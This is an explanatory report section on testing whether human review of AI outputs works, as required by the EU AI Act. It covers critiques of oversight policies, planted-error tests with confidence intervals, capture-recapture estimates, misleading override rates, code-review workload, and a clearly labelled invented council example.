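Organisations that do fall under Article 14 have little guidance on how to show that their oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance testing does not easily fit a requirement for human oversight. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The rest are still in development.

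### Do oversight rules legitimise flawed systems?

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that rules like these can do harm. Green starts from a survey of 41 policies and related documents. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that in all three approaches, a person's involvement is what makes it acceptable for a government to use the algorithm. This is less true of the AI Act, which combines oversight with other requirements.

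The next premise is that human involvement protects the public only if the person can tell when the algorithm is wrong and override it correctly. Green finds that people mostly can't. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode risk scores, but typically to detain people the algorithm had recommended releasing. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

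The evidence is more mixed than that conclusion suggests. Green cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of a screening tool's errors. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, reviewers caught most errors of some kinds but not of others. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) could explain such differences. It proposes that oversight is effective when overseers have the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, control over their own conduct, and intentions that fit the role. An analyst with twenty minutes to approve a summary of 60 interviews lacks access to that knowledge, however skilled they are. This is a good reply to the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, but it doesn't answer Green's complaint about the policies, which rarely require anyone to check whether those conditions hold.

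Green concludes that oversight rules legitimise flawed tools by creating a false sense of security and shifting blame to front-line staff. Allegheny County defended its tool by saying it had few, if any, unintended adverse effects because workers used their own discretion. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin accepted risk scores in sentencing as long as judges kept their discretion. These institutions used human discretion to defend algorithms, but the cases don't show that they would have given up the algorithms without that defence. The claim that oversight rules keep flawed tools in use is therefore plausible but unproven.

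Green would keep the reviewer. Under the alternative, "institutional oversight", an agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve that justification before the agency could use the algorithm. A small council may not be able to run a scientific trial for every tool it buys, but it can plant a few dozen errors in its own drafts and count how many its staff find. That would be more evidence than most of the policies in Green's survey require.

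### What overseers of AI agents need

Mitchell and colleagues argue that oversight becomes harder when an AI agent carries out many steps on its own, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". The supervisor has to pursue their own goal while approving actions, following the plan and judging the results. The agent produces plans and text faster than anyone can read them, and its repeated requests for permission lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Supervisors also get less practice at the task itself.

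They recommend reserving approvals for decisions that need human judgement and leaving mechanical checks to software. The agent should finish a logical unit of work and then show all the changes at once, so the overseer can judge related actions together. At important moments, the agent can ask the overseer questions such as "what evidence would change your mind?" Employers should provide breaks, rotate staff between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. The overseer should know the subject, should not benefit from approving the output and should not have targets that reward speed.

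Mitchell and colleagues did not test this programme, and some parts of it have a mixed record. For example, they recommend that people record their own view first, but doing so did little to help the participants who classified heart sounds. They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise. This difference is real, but it doesn't establish how well people will adapt.

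There is little evidence from real workplaces on how well reviewers perform. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most research on oversight is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. An organisation that wants to know how well its own reviewers perform has to measure them.

### Planting errors

The most direct way to test a review process is to plant errors in the work being reviewed. Mitchell and colleagues call these errors "canaries" and treat a missed one as direct evidence that a reviewer's judgement has deteriorated. A reviewer could also miss one by chance, so a test needs enough planted errors to estimate the catch rate.

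Suppose reviewers catch 14 of 40 seeded errors, a catch rate of 35%. A standard formula for the 95% interval around a proportion p from n seeds, with z = 1.96, is:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

This gives a range of about 22% to 50%. The test is good evidence that the reviewers miss at least half of such errors, but it can't distinguish a team that catches a quarter from one that catches nearly half. The formula also assumes that the 40 results are independent, so the true uncertainty is larger if, for example, one tired reviewer handled half the seeded errors.

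A test that planted only misspelt names would probably produce a high catch rate and reveal nothing about whether reviewers catch more serious errors. The best planted errors copy mistakes that the AI has made on the same kind of document. A log of reviewers' corrections contains only the mistakes that somebody caught, so the organisation should add errors that surfaced later, for example in complaints, and errors found in a slow check of some drafts against their sources.

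| Kind of seed | How to make it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong detail | Change a figure, name or date | "26 residents" becomes "36 residents" |
| Invented reason | Add a plausible cause that nobody gave | Residents like phone sign-in "because it is secure" |
| Omission | Delete every mention of a point and close the gap | The carers' complaint disappears |
| Slanted selection | Keep every statement true but drop one side | Three compliments stay and three complaints go |

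Omissions take the most care to plant. If a summary refers to three concerns but lists only two, the reviewer can spot the gap without opening the source. The missing point also has to be in material the reviewer has, or the test will measure whether they already knew it.

People may disagree about whether an omission or slanted selection is an error at all, as the clinicians in the *OmitEHR* study often did. Before the test, two people who know the source should therefore independently confirm that each planted omission or slant is a serious fault.

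Seeds should also be rare, because people report more errors when errors are common. If one draft in ten contains a seed, a test with 40 seeds takes 400 drafts. An organisation with fewer drafts can plant seeds more often, but the test will probably overstate how well its reviewers catch errors. The organisation should also count how often reviewers object to correct drafts.

Reviewers should know that the organisation plants errors, but not when. Someone other than the reviewers has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove them before anyone uses the draft. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missing a planted error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that measures like these can stop working once they become targets. Reviewers whose pay depends on catching planted errors may start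 looking for whatever seems planted. Reporting results for the whole procedure instead of for each person would reduce that temptation.

Even carefully made seeds can't reveal that a group is missing from the source or that the AI describes men and women differently. Finding a missing group takes a coverage check, and finding a difference in description takes a swap test.

### Comparing two reviewers

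If two people review the same draft separately, a team can use their findings to estimate how many real defects both missed, without planting any. The method is called capture-recapture. Biologists use it to count animals, for example by marking the fish from one catch, releasing them, and checking what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one reviewer finds 12 defects and another finds 10, with 6 in common. The first reviewer found 6 of the second reviewer's 10, which suggests that the first finds about 60% of all defects. If 12 defects are 60% of the total, the total is 20:

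estimated defects = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different defects, so about four remain. The estimate is rough because the numbers are small. A standard approximation puts the total between the 16 already found and about 25.

The calculation assumes that the second reviewer is equally likely to find a defect whether or not the first has found it. That assumption fails when the same AI draft has steered both reviewers. Suppose the draft has 30 defects. Twenty are wrong statements, which both reviewers can see on the page, and ten are missing needs that neither thinks of because the draft never mentions them. The first reviewer finds 60% of the wrong statements (12) and the second finds 50% (10). If they find them independently, they have 30% (6) in common, the same counts as before. The estimate is still 20 defects, which implies that the reviewers have found 80%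 of them, but the 16 they have found are only 53% of the actual 30.

The overlap is too large for the true total. Had the two reviews been independent across all 30 defects, the reviewers would have had only four in common:

30 × (12/30) × (10/30) = 4

Anything that leads both reviewers to the same defects has this effect, including the fact that some defects are easier to spot than others. When both reviewers worked from the same draft, the organisation should treat the estimate as a minimum.

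Article 14 requires at least two competent people to separately verify any identification made by a system that identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric features before anyone acts on it. There are exceptions for uses such as policing and border control. Separate checks are better than joint ones, but both people may still start from the match the system proposed.

Giving one reviewer the source without the draft can reduce the shared influence. That person lists what a good draft should contain, and someone else compares the list with the draft. The estimated total can then be much too high rather than too low, because if one reviewer finds mostly omissions and the other mostly wrong statements, they will have very few defects in common. The organisation should therefore make a separate estimate for each kind of defect.

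### Why a low override rate proves nothing

Many organisations already record how often reviewers change or reject the AI's output. A low override rate may mean that the AI is accurate, or that reviewers approve whatever they see. If reviewers can only accept or reject, then in terms of the catch rate q0 and its partner q1:

override rate = Pr(AI wrong) × q0 + Pr(AI right) × (1 − q1)

Very different situations can produce the same rate. In each row of this table, reviewers override 40 of 1,000 drafts, or 4%.

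| Situation | Wrong drafts | Wrong drafts rejected | Correct drafts rejected | Wrong drafts approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate AI, careful reviewers | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Inaccurate AI, weak reviewers | 200 | 40 | 0 | 160 |
| Inaccurate AI, reviewers who reject at random | 200 | 8 | 32 | 192 |

Trends are a little more informative. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, for fewer disagreements as the work gets more complex, and for reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Any of these could have an innocent explanation, since a better AI also leads to quicker reviews and fewer overrides, but they are good reasons to run a test with seeded errors. If overrides fall while reviewers keep catching the same share of comparable seeded errors, the drafts have probably improved.

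### Workload

A review process that passes a test in a quiet week may fail when the AI produces twice as many drafts. Software teams already face this problem because AI agents now write whole changes to a program and submit them for review.

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries with code review experience. Respondents did not reject changes just because an AI had written them. They were willing to spend time on a change if it was limited in scope, came with a reason that fitted the project and had gone through more than the standard automated tests. They also wanted a person who would answer questions and take responsibility for the code afterwards. When these are missing, the reviewer has to supply them, and Rahman and colleagues call this extra work "reviewability debt".

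In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) used language models to label the claims in a sample of 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads, then built a theory of how AI affects review. Practitioners disagreed sharply about whether review is becoming the bottleneck and whether people still need to do it. The theory's main claim is that the team's expertise and the way it organises review, rather than AI itself, determine whether software gets better or worse.

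Both studies report opinions, not observed behaviour. A developer may say in a survey that they would reject an untested change and still approve one at the end of a long day. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues add that AI may have written some of the posts, and that the posts over-represent enthusiastic early adopters and companies with something to sell.

Records of actual reviews are inconclusive too. In public code projects on GitHub, the same researchers found that the person who had run the agent was the only one to examine 40.1% of agent-written changes. The comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. The share of accepted agent-written changes that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the rate for human-written changes, about 14%, by early 2026. But the researchers cite another study in which reviewers became less careful over time. In their own data,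 the comparison between agent-written and human-written changes can reverse depending on whether the person who ran the agent counts as a reviewer. The records also don't show how many errors the reviewers caught.

A seeded test should therefore run at the normal pace of work, with the usual deadlines. An organisation that expects more drafts can repeat the test at the higher pace, but with 40 seeds at each pace it could reliably detect only differences of about 30 percentage points or more in the share of seeds caught. It could also adopt the survey respondents' conditions and review only drafts that come with links to their sources and the name of someone responsible for them.

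### When to stop relying on review

The organisation should decide before the test how many faulty drafts it can accept, because after a poor result it will be tempting to lower the standard. It also needs to know how many faulty drafts the AI produces, which takes a slow check of a sample that nobody has reviewed. Together, these determine the catch rate it needs:

catch rate needed = 1 − (faulty drafts it can accept per 100 ÷ faulty drafts the AI produces per 100)

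The organisation can rely on the review if the whole 95% interval from the seeded test is above this figure, and should stop if the whole interval is below it. If the interval contains the figure, the organisation should add another safeguard and repeat the test with more planted errors, then stop if the new interval still contains the figure. It should also test again when it adopts a new model, reviews a new kind of document or gives reviewers a heavier workload.

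#### Example (invented): the council's interview summaries

The council now interviews residents about all its services. An AI system writes a one-page summary of each interview, an analyst approves it, and managers read only the summary. The analysts correct about 9 summaries in 100, and the managers assume the other 91 were sound.

The council decides that at most 5 in every 100 summaries may reach managers with a serious wrong statement, and at most 5 with a serious omission or slant. Two staff members then compare 50 unreviewed summaries with the recordings. They find serious wrong statements in 5 and serious omissions or slants in 10 others. Over the next two months, a colleague plants 40 errors in 400 summaries, and the analysts catch 14 of the errors.

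| | Wrong or invented statements | Omissions and slanted selection |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty summaries per 100, before review | 10 | 20 |
| Catch rate needed | 50% | 75% |
| Seeds caught | 11 of 20 (55%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| 95% interval | 34% to 74% | 5% to 36% |
| Decision | Plant more errors | Stop relying on review |

At these rates, the analysts would correct five or six wrong statements and three omissions in every 100 summaries, which matches the 9 corrections that had reassured the managers. Another 17 summaries would reach the managers with a serious omission or slant. The decision would be the same if the AI's true rate of omissions were only 11 in 100, near the bottom of the 95% interval for 10 out of 50. The analysts would then need to catch about 55% of omissions, well above the 36% at the top of their interval.

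The council stops relying on the analysts to notice omissions. Interviewers list each resident's main problems right after the interview, before they see the AI's summary, and the analyst compares the summary with the list. The council will plant new omissions to test this procedure. If the procedure also fails, staff will write the summaries themselves. To catch wrong statements, the analysts start checking every claim against the recording while the council plants another 40 errors.

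The council also tests its review of AI-written user stories for a housing repairs service. Two analysts review the draft separately and find 12 and 10 defects, with 6 in common, which gives an estimated total of 20 defects, four of them not yet found. A third analyst, who has the interviews but not the stories, lists what residents need. Seven of those needs have no story, and the first two analysts had noticed only one of the seven. This brings the number of known defects to 22, more than the estimated total. The council adds the missing stories but doesn't give the set to the developers until someone who hasn't seen it has also gone through the complaints file.
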